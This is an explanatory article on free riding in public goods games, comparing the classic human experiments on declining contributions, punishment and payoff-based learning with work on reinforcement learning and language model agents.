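# Free riding in public goods games played by learning agents

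## Public goods games and what counts as a free rider

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to something that benefits all of them equally. A member who contributes nothing still gets the benefit, and economists call that member a free rider. Social scientists have run these games with people since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have run them with reinforcement learning agents, which start with no information about the game and learn from the rewards they receive, and with language models, which are given the rules as text and respond with a decision. People typically contribute a lot at first and less as the game goes on. Whether programs show the same pattern depends partly on how the experimenter defines free riding, and definitions vary between experiments.

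A public good benefits every member of a group whether or not they helped to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists usually require such a good to be non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it) and non-rivalrous (one person's enjoyment leaves just as much for everyone else). National defence has both properties and a bag of rice has neither. Fish in the sea fall in between, because it is hard to keep boats out but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the rest. Economists call such a shared stock a common-pool resource.

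Many social scientists once assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this does not follow, even if every member of the group is rational and would gain. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, restates the argument using farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not determine whether it passes. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group, and in a group of a million, a millionth. Olson allowed that small groups may provide some of the good, though usually too little. Large groups need coercion or a separate reward that only contributors receive, such as cheap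 insurance for union members. He granted that a group of altruists might act together, but thought the possibility had no practical importance.

### The linear game

Experimenters usually test this argument with a linear public goods game. Each player receives the same number of tokens and decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many to keep and how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the total contributed by a fixed number and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing:

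payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier ÷ group size) × total contributions

The fraction in brackets is the marginal per capita return, which is what a contributor personally gets back from each token contributed. If it is below 1, players lose money on every token they contribute, and they lose the same amount whatever the others do, because the others' contributions enter the sum separately. Each player's best choice is therefore always to contribute nothing. Everyone contributing nothing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. But each token in the pool turns into as many tokens as the multiplier, so if the multiplier is above 1, every token kept back makes the group as a whole poorer. Both conditions hold when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players.

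*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used groups of four students in Zurich, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. The marginal per capita return is 1.6 ÷ 4, or 0.4. If all four players contribute everything, the pool of 80 becomes 128 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one free rides, the pool of 60 becomes 96, which is 24 for each player. The free rider also keeps his 20 tokens and ends with 44. Compared with full contribution, he gains 12, the other three lose 8 each, and the group total falls from 128 to 116.

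| Other players who contribute all 20 tokens | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Group size matters in the way Olson described. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of the game on groups of seven language model agents, also with 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. With all seven sharing one pool, the marginal per capita return falls to about 0.23. Full contribution still pays 32 each, but a lone free rider now gets about 47. (The payoffs they report for full contribution and for none are 52 and 40, because their design hands out another 20 tokens for rewarding and punishing other players.)

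Olson's exception for small groups does not apply here, because with a multiplier of 1.6, even a player in a group of two would get back only 0.8 of each token they contributed. A self-interested player would therefore contribute nothing. But in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), 44 students played the four-person game once, anonymously and for money, and contributed an average of 6.7 tokens out of 20. So either the motives Olson set aside or mistakes are common enough to matter, at least at these stakes.

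### Four working definitions

In the strict sense, a free rider benefits from the public good and contributes nothing to it. An experimenter has to turn this definition into something they can count.

One way to identify free riders is to ask people for their plans. Fischbacher and colleagues gave each player a table with 21 rows, one for every average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20, and asked how much the player would give in each case. A free rider is someone who enters zero in all 21 rows. To give players a reason to answer truthfully, the experimenters picked one member of each group at random and used that member's table to set their actual contribution. This method separates free riders from conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute, or are expected to contribute, more. The two can look the same in a single round of play, because a conditional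 cooperator who expects nothing from the others will also give nothing.

People do not always act on their plans, though. The 13 players who entered only zeros also had to make an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do, and they gave 2.0 tokens on average. The standard deviation was large (5.3), so a few large gifts probably account for most of that average. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player might give in order to draw a larger gift from the member whose table counts. But this is an unlikely explanation, because an extra token raises the average of the three ordinary contributions by only a third of a token. If the fourth player matches the average exactly, the giver gets back about 0.53 tokens for the one given. Some of these people were perhaps confused, or more generous than their tables suggested. Fischbacher and Gächter found a similar gap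 over ten rounds: 23% of their participants planned to give zero whatever happened, but only 14% gave zero in every round. The definition also errs by excluding a player who plans to give one token in every case. Researchers have not applied it uniformly, either. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications and found that the criteria for sorting people into types varied between them.

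Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues instead set a threshold, counting an agent as a free rider if it contributes 25% of its endowment or less, which means 5 tokens or fewer out of 20. This catches a player who gives a single token just for show, but it produces odd results near the cutoff. In the four-player example, someone who gives 6 tokens while the others give 20 earns 40.4 against their 26.4, and does not count as a free rider. If all four players give 5 tokens, each earns 23, more than they would have had without a pool. All four count as free riders, although none of them is taking advantage of the others. The threshold is also weak in games with contribution decay, the fall in average contributions over the rounds of a repeated game. Late in such a game, many conditional cooperators will have dropped below 5 tokens because the others did. The count of free riders then rises even if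 nobody's willingness to match the others has changed.

In games where agents move around a map, there may be no tokens to count. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), Köster, McKee and colleagues built a world in which agents eat berries and can replant them in another colour. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster they ripen. The paper defines a free rider as an agent that eats berries but never plants any. An agent can avoid this label by planting once in thousands of moves, or by planting over the most common colour, which slows the ripening of the berries most agents depend on. The definition can also include agents that have done nothing wrong. When Köster and colleagues started the field in a single colour, the agents ate as much as the game allows and planted nothing, so they all counted as free riders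 even though they had nothing left to provide.

The last approach is to add a program that never contributes to the group. The experimenter then knows which player is the free rider and can watch how the others respond. This approach doesn't detect players who learn to free ride, and it gives no evidence about why anyone would. The program must also consume something, because a player that neither contributes nor consumes is inactive rather than free riding. Some of the group's loss comes directly from the missing contribution. In the token example, replacing one full contributor with a permanent free rider lowers the group's total from 128 to 116 tokens before anyone has reacted, so only a loss beyond those 12 tokens reflects a change in the other players.

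Under all four definitions, players can also count as free riders in a group where nobody contributes, but the term fits badly there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes between a good that some people produce while others ride free and a good that nobody produces. Both are free rider problems, but nobody rides free in the second case because there is no good to benefit from.

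### Behaviour that resembles free riding

An agent may contribute nothing because it never found out how. Fischbacher and Gächter started a session only after every participant had answered ten questions about the rules correctly. Köster and colleagues' agents get no rules and have to discover by trial and error that planting is possible and that it leads to reward, which comes only later, when berries ripen, and goes largely to others. If the training record shows that an agent contributed regularly and then stopped, it plainly had the ability, but an agent whose contributions never rose above the level of random movement may not have. An experimenter can also reward contributing directly for a while. If the agent learns to contribute and stops once the extra reward ends, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

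Specialists are a harder case. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied people and programs in a game where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Groups that took turns at cleaning tended to collect more apples. At any given moment some members of such a group are picking fruit while another works, and a snapshot would count them as free riders when they are only waiting for their turn. Measuring over a whole game solves that problem. It does not settle the case of an agent that always picks while another always cleans. The arrangement may be efficient, since nobody wastes time walking back and forth, but in this game each player scores only the apples they collect themselves. Unless the cleaner gets a fair share of the harvest, a sensible division of labour for the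 group is also a free ride for the pickers. (In the token game the question does not arise, because everyone's tokens are worth the same to the pool.)

Idleness in a team with one joint reward differs from free riding because the players' interests do not conflict, so self-interest cannot explain it. Suppose the experimenter pays each of the four players in the token example the group's total instead of their own earnings. A player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute now receives 116 instead of the 128 they would get by contributing, and so loses 12 tokens by a choice that earned the free rider 12 extra. Programs trained on a joint reward still sometimes end up idle, and machine learning researchers call them lazy agents. This usually happens because the reward depends mostly on what teammates do, and the agent cannot tell what its own actions added.

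### Failing to provide and taking too much

People can let a group down by giving too little or by taking too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding treats both as contribution problems, since members have to give up resources to create something in the first case and restrain themselves to avoid spoiling something in the second. Economists call the first provision, as in the token game, and the second appropriation, as in a fishery. If everyone has free access to a fishery and fishes without limit until the stock is gone, the result is a tragedy of the commons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their game with earlier work in which language model agents extracted from a shared resource.

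The line between public goods and common-pool resources is partly a matter of description. The 80 tokens in the example could instead start out in the pool, with each player allowed to take up to 20 and the experimenter multiplying whatever remains by 1.6 and sharing it out. Taking 20 tokens in this version earns a player exactly as much as contributing none did in the original. Real common-pool resources also differ from public goods in that they are rival and past use affects the current supply. In a fishery, one boat's catch is unavailable to the next boat, and a heavy catch this year leaves fewer fish to breed.

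Replanting berries is a form of provision. An agent that plants gives up time it could have spent eating, and the faster ripening benefits any agent that likes to eat there. The good is not perfectly public, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge, because a ripe berry that one agent eats is no longer available to its neighbour. But eating only turns a ripe berry unripe. The plant survives, and how fast it ripens again depends on how many plants share its colour, not on how many berries the agents have eaten. Agents therefore cannot deplete the field by eating too much, as overfishing depletes a fishery, but the group loses out when they plant too little.

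### Learning agents and the meaning of "over time"

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a number as its reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. The sum weights a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. The agents of Köster and colleagues are model-free, meaning they keep running estimates of how well things have turned out and revise them gradually, without working out consequences in advance. Each has its own neural network and learns only from its own experience. Such an agent contributes less because contributing has brought it less reward than the other things it tried, not because it reasons that nobody will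 miss its contribution. McKee and colleagues observe that standard algorithms of this kind fail at collective action for this reason, and their own agents cooperate with the help of an added internal reward for keeping up with the group's contributions.

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many moves in which players cooperate or defect through whole courses of behaviour rather than single choices. A player in the token game cooperates by naming a number, but in a sequential dilemma the actions are moves like stepping forward or turning left, and it takes a long string of them to tend or neglect a field. A cooperator mainly gives up time. An agent has to learn how to carry out a strategy as well as whether the strategy is worthwhile, and the experimenter has to decide afterwards which strings of moves count as cooperation.

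Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, show whether a game is a dilemma. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate, and two lines show the payoffs of cooperating and defecting. In the token game tabulated above, the cooperation line rises from 8 to 32 and the defection line from 20 to 44. A player therefore always earns 12 more by defecting, yet everyone earns more under universal cooperation (32) than under universal defection (20). The lines for a sequential game can't be calculated from a formula, so researchers combine cooperating and defecting policies in different proportions and record the average rewards. The lines need not be parallel, and they may cross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding uses policing as an example. Joining a local patrol may be worthwhile for a person where there is no police force, but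 the same person does better by not paying for a police force that millions of others already fund. Similarly, an agent that contributes when few others do and stops when many do may have been pursuing its own reward throughout.

Differences in time scale also complicate comparisons between people and programs. Fischbacher and Gächter's participants played ten rounds in a session of about 90 minutes, while a standard run for Köster and colleagues lasts ten million steps, in episodes of 8,000 frames each. When contributions fall across training, the curve includes the period when the agents are still learning how the game works. People who have passed ten control questions start with a much better understanding of the game, although economists disagree about how well they understand their incentives. Contributions can also fall within a single episode. An agent that has stopped learning may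 still plant early and eat late because its fixed policy responds to the field filling up.

Language models fit neither pattern neatly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents played 15 rounds and could see their own decisions and reasoning from the previous five. Their weights did not change during the game, so any trend has to come from the history they were shown. The game's length and form are much closer to those of the human experiments than to ten million steps of training. But a language model's training data very probably included text about public goods games and how people behave in them.

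## The decline of contributions in human groups

In a repeated public goods game, people usually contribute about half of their tokens at first and less as the rounds go by. Ledyard (1994), in *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research*, put contributions in a typical one-round game at 40% to 60% of the level that would be best for the group, which in the linear game means 40% to 60% of the players' tokens. Contributions in the opening rounds of longer games are mostly similar, but those in the final rounds vary much more. Among the early experiments in the survey, contributions fell from 50% to 9% in one by Isaac, McCue and Plott, but only from 51% to 37% in one by Isaac, Walker and Thomas.

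That second average combines two very different results. Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) set the marginal per capita return at 0.3 for some groups and 0.75 for others. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 43% to 17% at the lower return but hardly changed at the higher one. A contributor loses 70% of each token at the lower return and only 25% at the higher. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, and Fischbacher and Gächter used returns between these two and found clear declines.

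| Experiment | Marginal per capita return | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas | 0.3 | 43% | 26% | 17% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, fitted line | 0.4 | 39% | 26% | 10% |
| Andreoni, fixed groups | 0.5 | 48% | 37% | 12% |
| Andreoni, reshuffled groups | 0.5 | 51% | 46% | 24% |
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas | 0.75 | 60% | 67% | 57% |

The decline is mostly gradual, but contributions in fixed groups can drop sharply at the end. In Andreoni's fixed groups, the share of players who gave nothing rose from 17% in round 1 to 40% in round 9, and then to 70% in round 10.

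Large groups are another exception. Ledyard reports that Isaac, Walker and Williams found no decline with repetition in groups of 40 and 100. Unlike in an ordinary laboratory session, most of these participants earned course credit instead of cash, and each round ran for several days. The course credit probably doesn't explain the high contributions, though, since contributions were slightly higher in three 40-person sessions that paid cash.

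Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups to see which features of a game affect contributions. Average contributions were higher when the marginal per capita return was higher, when players could communicate, and when groups stayed together. They were lower when players had unequal endowments, when players had been in such experiments before, and when experimenters asked players what they expected the others to do. This last result matters for the Zurich experiment, described below, which depends on that question.

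### Andreoni's restart

In the 1980s, economists had two standard explanations for why contributions decline. One was that people need a few rounds to learn that contributing loses them money, so the average falls as more of them learn it. The other was that players understand this immediately but contribute for strategic reasons. A selfish player who thinks the others may keep contributing as long as contributions stay high can expect to earn more by contributing early. This incentive weakens as the end approaches and disappears in the last round. Both explanations predict a decline, so observing one in an ordinary repeated game doesn't show which is correct.

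Andreoni tried to separate learning from strategy by removing the opportunity for strategy. He recruited 70 economics students at the University of Michigan and gave each of them 50 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to its owner if kept, or half a cent to each of the five group members if contributed. Thirty students, the Partners, stayed in the same group for ten rounds. A computer put the other 40, the Strangers, into new groups after every round. Strangers never knew which of the other 19 people in their session were in their group, so they had little to gain from trying to influence anyone's later choices. Players learned only the group total and their own earnings, so nobody could identify a free rider.

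If strategy keeps contributions up, Partners should give more than Strangers, at least until the end is near. Partners gave less in all ten rounds, averaging 16.6 tokens against 20.7 for Strangers. In round 10, when neither group had any later rounds to consider, 70% of Partners and 42.5% of Strangers gave nothing. Andreoni counted this gap as evidence against the learning explanation too, because both groups had had ten rounds to learn. Ledyard was not convinced, because Strangers faced a noisier environment and may have learned more slowly.

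The restart is better evidence. After round 10 in the second of his two runs, with 15 Partners and 20 Strangers, Andreoni told the subjects that they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds, though he had the budget for only three. Partners returned almost to their starting level, giving on average 0.2 tokens less in round 11 than in round 1. Six of the 15 gave the same amount as in round 1, five gave more and four gave less. Their contributions then stayed close to the levels of the first three rounds. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens in round 10 to 14.5 in round 11, but fell to 5.3 by round 13.

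The restart changed neither the payoffs nor the rules. If people had learned to free ride because contributing loses money, they would still have known this after the restart, and contributions should have stayed low. Isaac and Walker had already seen something similar when they brought back people who had played in earlier experiments. Their contributions also started high and then declined.

Andreoni acknowledged that the restart does not rule out a more complicated kind of learning. Players may understand a single round but not how to reason backwards from the last one. If nobody will contribute in round 10, nothing done in round 9 can affect it, so there is no reason to contribute in round 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who had not reasoned this way could still think it worthwhile to contribute at the start of a new series. Andreoni doubted that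 more practice would change much. Selten and Stoecker had people play a two-person version of the dilemma in series of ten rounds, with a new partner for each series. Even after 25 series, cooperation still returned at the start of each one.

The fifteen Partners formed only three groups, so replication matters here. Croson repeated the experiment in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), with groups of four and a full ten rounds after the restart. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) compares the two sets of results. In both, the restart affected Partners much more than Strangers. But in Croson's first ten rounds, Partners gave more than Strangers, the reverse of the original result. Across the 13 comparisons that Andreoni and Croson collected, Partners gave more in five, Strangers gave more in four, and four showed no difference.

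This weakens the case against strategy. A restart gives Partners ten new rounds in which early contributions might pay off, so strategic players have good reason to contribute again. Andreoni could dismiss this explanation because his Partners had contributed less than his Strangers, but that finding has not held up, and Croson judged her own results compatible with strategic play. The restart is therefore strong evidence against the simple learning explanation but much weaker evidence about strategy. However, strategy can't fully explain the decline, because contributions also fell among Strangers.

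Kindness is another possible explanation. Andreoni and Croson describe a later experiment with reshuffled groups in which Andreoni paid some players according to how their earnings ranked against everyone else's. Contributing can only lower a player's rank, so he attributed any contributions in this version to confusion. By this measure, confusion accounted for at least a third of the cooperation in the ordinary game and kindness for at least 43%. Many players seemed to know that free riding paid best long before they started doing it. They first tried to get others to cooperate and gave up when that failed.

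### The Zurich experiment

To test whether people stop contributing because others disappoint them, an experimenter needs to know how much each person would contribute at any given level of contributions by others, and what level that person expects. Fischbacher and Gächter measured both in 140 students, none of them economists. In one part of the session, the students filled in the 21-row table of planned contributions. In the other, they played ten rounds of the four-person game, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each round to limit strategic play.

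In each of the ten rounds, players chose a contribution and then guessed the average contribution of the other three. According to the instructions in Fischbacher and Gächter's web appendix, an exact guess earned three points, a guess off by one earned two, and a guess off by two earned one. The researchers kept these payments small so that players would not use their guesses to insure against a bad round.

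They sorted the tables into types:

| Type | Share of players | What the player's table looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 55% | gives more when the others give more |
| Free rider | 23% | gives nothing whatever the others give |
| Triangle contributor | 12% | gives more as the others give more, up to a point, and then less |
| Unclassifiable | 10% | no clear pattern |

Half of the sessions began with the table and half ended with it. Fischbacher and Gächter found no significant difference between the two sets of tables. Players who completed the table last had just seen contributions collapse over ten rounds, but they were still about as willing to respond to others' generosity as players who completed it first. So the decline probably did not come from a change in that willingness.

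Conditional cooperators vary a great deal in how fully they match others. Only 13 of the 140 players entered a table that matched the others one for one. The Zurich researchers use the term "imperfect conditional cooperators" for people who match others only in part. The average table across all players is close to a straight line, in which a player gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token in the others' average. If the others give 10 tokens on average, the player gives about 5.2, and if they give all 20, about 9.5.

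In the ten-round part, average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions. The amount players expected others to give also fell. In almost every round of every session, players gave less on average than they expected from the others.

The tables predicted behaviour fairly well but not exactly. Leaving out the unclassifiable players, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that a contribution was close to a weighted average of what the player's table prescribed (weight 0.44) and what the player expected the others to give (weight 0.55). Someone who expected 10 and whose table prescribed 5 would therefore give between 7 and 8. People were more generous in the rounds than in their tables, especially early on. In the second half of the game, the weight on the table rose to 0.61 and the weight on the expectation fell to 0.38. They suggest that players may have given extra at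 first to encourage others, even though the groups kept changing.

### How expectations change

Fischbacher and Gächter also estimated how players revised their expectations from one round to the next:

new belief = 0.415 × others' average contribution last round + 0.569 × old belief + 0.118

Players move their expectations only part of the way towards what they have just seen, so a player who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. The weights on the earlier expectation and the observed contribution add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so a player whose expectation turns out to be right will hardly change it. Once the equation includes these two terms, the round number makes no significant difference. Players lowered their expectations because others had given less than they expected, not merely because the game had gone on.

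An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to a decline. Suppose everyone expects the others to give 10 tokens each, and gives 80% of that amount. After each round, they set their new belief halfway between their old belief and what they saw others give.

| Round | Belief about the others | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
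| 5 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

Nobody in this group is a free rider. Everyone gives 80% of what they expect the others to give, so contributions fall short of expectations in every round, and both fall by a tenth from one round to the next. If everyone gave the full amount they expected from the others, contributions would stay at 10. If they gave 80% but expected each round to repeat the last one exactly, contributions would fall to about 1.1 by round ten, so people's reluctance to revise their beliefs slows the decline.

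### The simulations

Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds to find out which part of this process drove the decline in Zurich. They started from the participants' real first-round contributions and beliefs, kept the real sequence of groups, and combined three rules for contributing with two rules for forming beliefs.

| How simulated players contribute | Belief: others will repeat the last round | Belief: the estimated rule |
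|---|---|---|
| All match their belief fully | Stable at about 8 | Stable at about 8 |
| Each follows their own preferences | Falls much faster than in reality | Close to the real decline |
| All follow the same average table | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off |

With full matching, contributions did not fall under either belief rule, so the way people form beliefs cannot have caused the decline by itself. Contributions fell when the simulated players matched each other only in part. The version with each player's own preferences and the estimated belief rule tracked the real averages almost perfectly, but this is a little less impressive because Fischbacher and Gächter had estimated the rule's weights from the same ten rounds. The comparison between versions is more informative, since the other versions fit worse.

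Their claim that contributions would decline without any free riders is based on the bottom row of the table. In those simulations, all players are identical and willing to give something. But the average table includes the zeros of the 23% who were free riders, so free riders still influence the result. Without those zeros, the other 77% give an average of about 1.2 tokens plus 0.55 for each token in the others' average. If everyone followed this line and expected the last round to repeat itself, contributions would start at 8, drop to 5.6 and then 4.3, and settle at about 2.8. With the free riders' zeros included, they would settle at about 1.7. The claim therefore holds, although free riders make the decline faster and deeper.

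The simulations with identical players level off because the average person gives almost one token even when others give nothing, which keeps contributions above zero. People's actual contributions kept falling in the last rounds, and only the simulations with different types of player reproduced this decline.

This model does not predict Andreoni's restart effect. Under the estimated rule, a player's belief in round 11 would depend on the low belief and low contributions of round 10, and announcing a restart would not change it. Conditional cooperation can account for the jump only if people take the restart as a sign that others will contribute more again. This is plausible, especially for Partners, who all heard the announcement and knew they would stay together, but Andreoni did not ask his players what they expected. The simulations also do not test the main rival explanation, payoff-based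 learning, in which people respond to their own past earnings and not to what others did.

### What stops the decline

If contributions fall because people keep disappointing each other, grouping the more generous people together should help sustain contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter cite several experiments that grouped contributors with contributors and free riders with free riders. Contributions largely stabilised in the groups without free riders. This supports the idea that people respond to what others give, but it fits less well with the claim that partial matching of others' contributions is enough to cause a decline. Perhaps sorting people by their contributions also groups together those who match almost fully, and they would seldom disappoint each other.

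Raising the return on contributions or letting people talk also increases contributions. Kim and Walker raised the marginal per capita return twice during a game, from 0.02 to 0.05 and then to 0.07, and Ledyard reports that contributions rose significantly each time. In a one-round game with groups of eight, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee found that 31% of players contributed without communication and 71% with it. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, reports that advice and expressions of disapproval also help conditional cooperators keep contributions high.

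The best-known remedy is costly punishment. In the basic game, a conditional cooperator annoyed with a free rider can respond only by giving less, which hurts everyone in the group. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings.

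In the four-player example from the previous section, three players contribute all 20 tokens and earn 24 each, while the free rider earns 44. Suppose each contributor then spends two tokens on punishing the free rider, and each token spent takes three from him. He loses 18 tokens and ends with 26, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. The contributors end with 22 each, and any one of them would have done better to let the other two punish him. Punishment is itself a public good, so purely selfish players would not provide it, at least when the game is about to end or the groups are about to change.

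People punish free riders even when they have to pay to do it. Fehr and Gächter found that players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further a free rider's contribution fell below the rest of the group's. With punishment available, groups could reach and maintain almost full contributions. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), they made sure that no two players met more than once, so a punisher could not gain if the target contributed more later. Players still paid to punish, and contributions rose instead of falling.

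Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies of punishment in public goods games, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. Punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people generally trust each other. One might have expected the opposite, since people have little else to rely on where trust is low.

In these experiments the researchers decided whether players could punish. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports an experiment in which players could repeatedly choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Most chose the group without sanctions at first. Contributions then collapsed in that group and rose in the other, and by the end nearly everyone had moved to the group with sanctions.

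## Whether people decline because they learn from their earnings

Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation of the decline assumes that people understand the game and respond to each other. Under the confused-learners hypothesis, neither assumption is true. People would contribute at first because they are unsure or mistaken about what contributing costs them, and would contribute less as they learn from their earnings that it doesn't pay (payoff-based learning).

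The dispute matters for learning agents because a selfish reinforcement learning agent learns only from its own reward. If people's contributions decline through payoff-based learning, such agents' contributions should decline for the same reason. If people cut back because others disappoint them, an agent's contributions might still decline in the same way, but for a different reason, and a remedy that works on people might fail on the agent. For example, telling players that most others are contributing could keep conditional cooperators contributing but have no effect on a payoff-based learner.

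In an ordinary experiment, players see both what the others gave and what they earned, and the two rise and fall together. Suppose a player gives 10 tokens in a round when the others give a lot. A conditional cooperator will give again because the others did, and a payoff-based learner will because giving 10 seemed to work. If the others then give less, the player's earnings fall, and both kinds of player have a reason to change how much they give.

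### The Lausanne feedback experiment

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of feedback. They put 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, into 154 groups of four that stayed together for nine rounds. The payoffs were the same as in the Zurich experiment, and only the feedback after each round differed. Players shown contributions saw each person's decision in the first year's sessions and the group average in the second year's.

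| Feedback after each round | Groups | Decline per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% when players saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only contributions. The decline was steeper by 1.7 percentage points per round when players saw only their earnings (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7).

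This comparison has two weaknesses. First, players who saw only their earnings could still have been responding to each other, because anyone who understands the payoffs can work out from their own earnings how much the others gave in total. A player who gave 20 tokens and earned 24, for example, can calculate that the other three gave 40 between them. Second, these players had read that nobody would be able to know what they had invested, which removes encouraging the others as a reason to give.

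Comparing the groups that saw only contributions with those that saw both contributions and earnings avoids these problems. Everyone in these groups could see what the others gave, so they could calculate the earnings figure themselves. Seeing it should have made no difference to a player who understood the game, but contributions fell 1.5 points per round faster in the groups that saw it (interval 0.4 to 2.5). This is the best evidence in the experiment for payoff-based learning. Showing contributions as well as earnings, rather than earnings alone, made no significant difference.

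Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that seeing others' contributions had a negligible effect, but their data don't establish that. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in the groups that saw others' contributions than in the groups that saw nothing. The difference was not significant, but its confidence interval runs from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower, so an effect as large as the one they found for earnings is still possible.

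Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept the rules of the game and varied only the feedback, because critics of earlier tests had objected that modifying the game may change behaviour in unknown ways. But feedback can also change how people see the game. A running display of earnings may draw attention to money, which could make players more selfish without teaching them anything new about the payoffs. The same doubt applies to *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017), which found that people in a different, competitive game cooperated less in the long run if they had information about their own payoffs.

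### Contributions to computers

Before the nine rounds, each Lausanne participant played one round with three computer players, knowing that the computers chose at random and that no other person would gain or lose from the decision. Someone who understands the payoffs and cares only about people should give nothing. But 82% gave something, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. With human partners, contributions started at 47%. If giving to computers measures confusion, confusion could account for most of what people gave each other at the start.

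Participants played with the computers again after the nine rounds and gave 27% to 35% of their tokens, depending on the feedback they had received. Contributions to computers fell more among those who had seen their earnings. A conditional cooperator who has lost faith in other people has no reason to give less to computers that play at random, so this result also supports the view that people learn about payoffs. Some of that learning may have needed no feedback, since the groups that received none also gave the computers less the second time, by 9% of their tokens. They could reread the instructions at any point and had time to think.

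At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should base their contribution on what the others contribute. 25% correctly answered no, 53% answered yes and 19% answered "sometimes". Someone who thinks the answer is yes might match others' contributions for purely selfish reasons. Burton-Chellew and Guérin therefore suspect that the types in the Zurich experiment are really levels of understanding, and point out that the percentages giving each answer resemble the usual shares of conditional cooperators and free riders. The resemblance alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that 86% of those who did not answer correctly had given to the computers in the first test, compared with 69% of those who did.

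But 69% is a lot for people who could answer the question. Even in the second test, just before the question, 49% of them gave the computers something. Ignorance of the payoffs can hardly explain all of this. Giving 8 tokens cost a participant only about 0.12 Swiss francs, so some people may have given out of habit or without much thought.

The participants' descriptions of their own motives were also mixed. Of the 568 asked about the rounds with people, 60% reported selfish motives, with 54% saying they had wanted to make as much money as possible and 6% to make more than the others. The rest said they had wanted either to avoid unequal outcomes (28%) or to help the group even at their own expense (12%).

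### Black box games

Experimenters can avoid the problem of people being kind to computers by hiding the social side of the game. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, gave 216 people in Oxford 20 virtual coins each per round and let them put any number into a "black box". The instructions described the box as a mathematical function with a fixed part and a chance part. The players were actually in a public goods game, and the chance part was what the other players had put in. They saw only their own input, output and net payoff. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five mentioned anything social, and more than half wrote about risk, gambling or investing.

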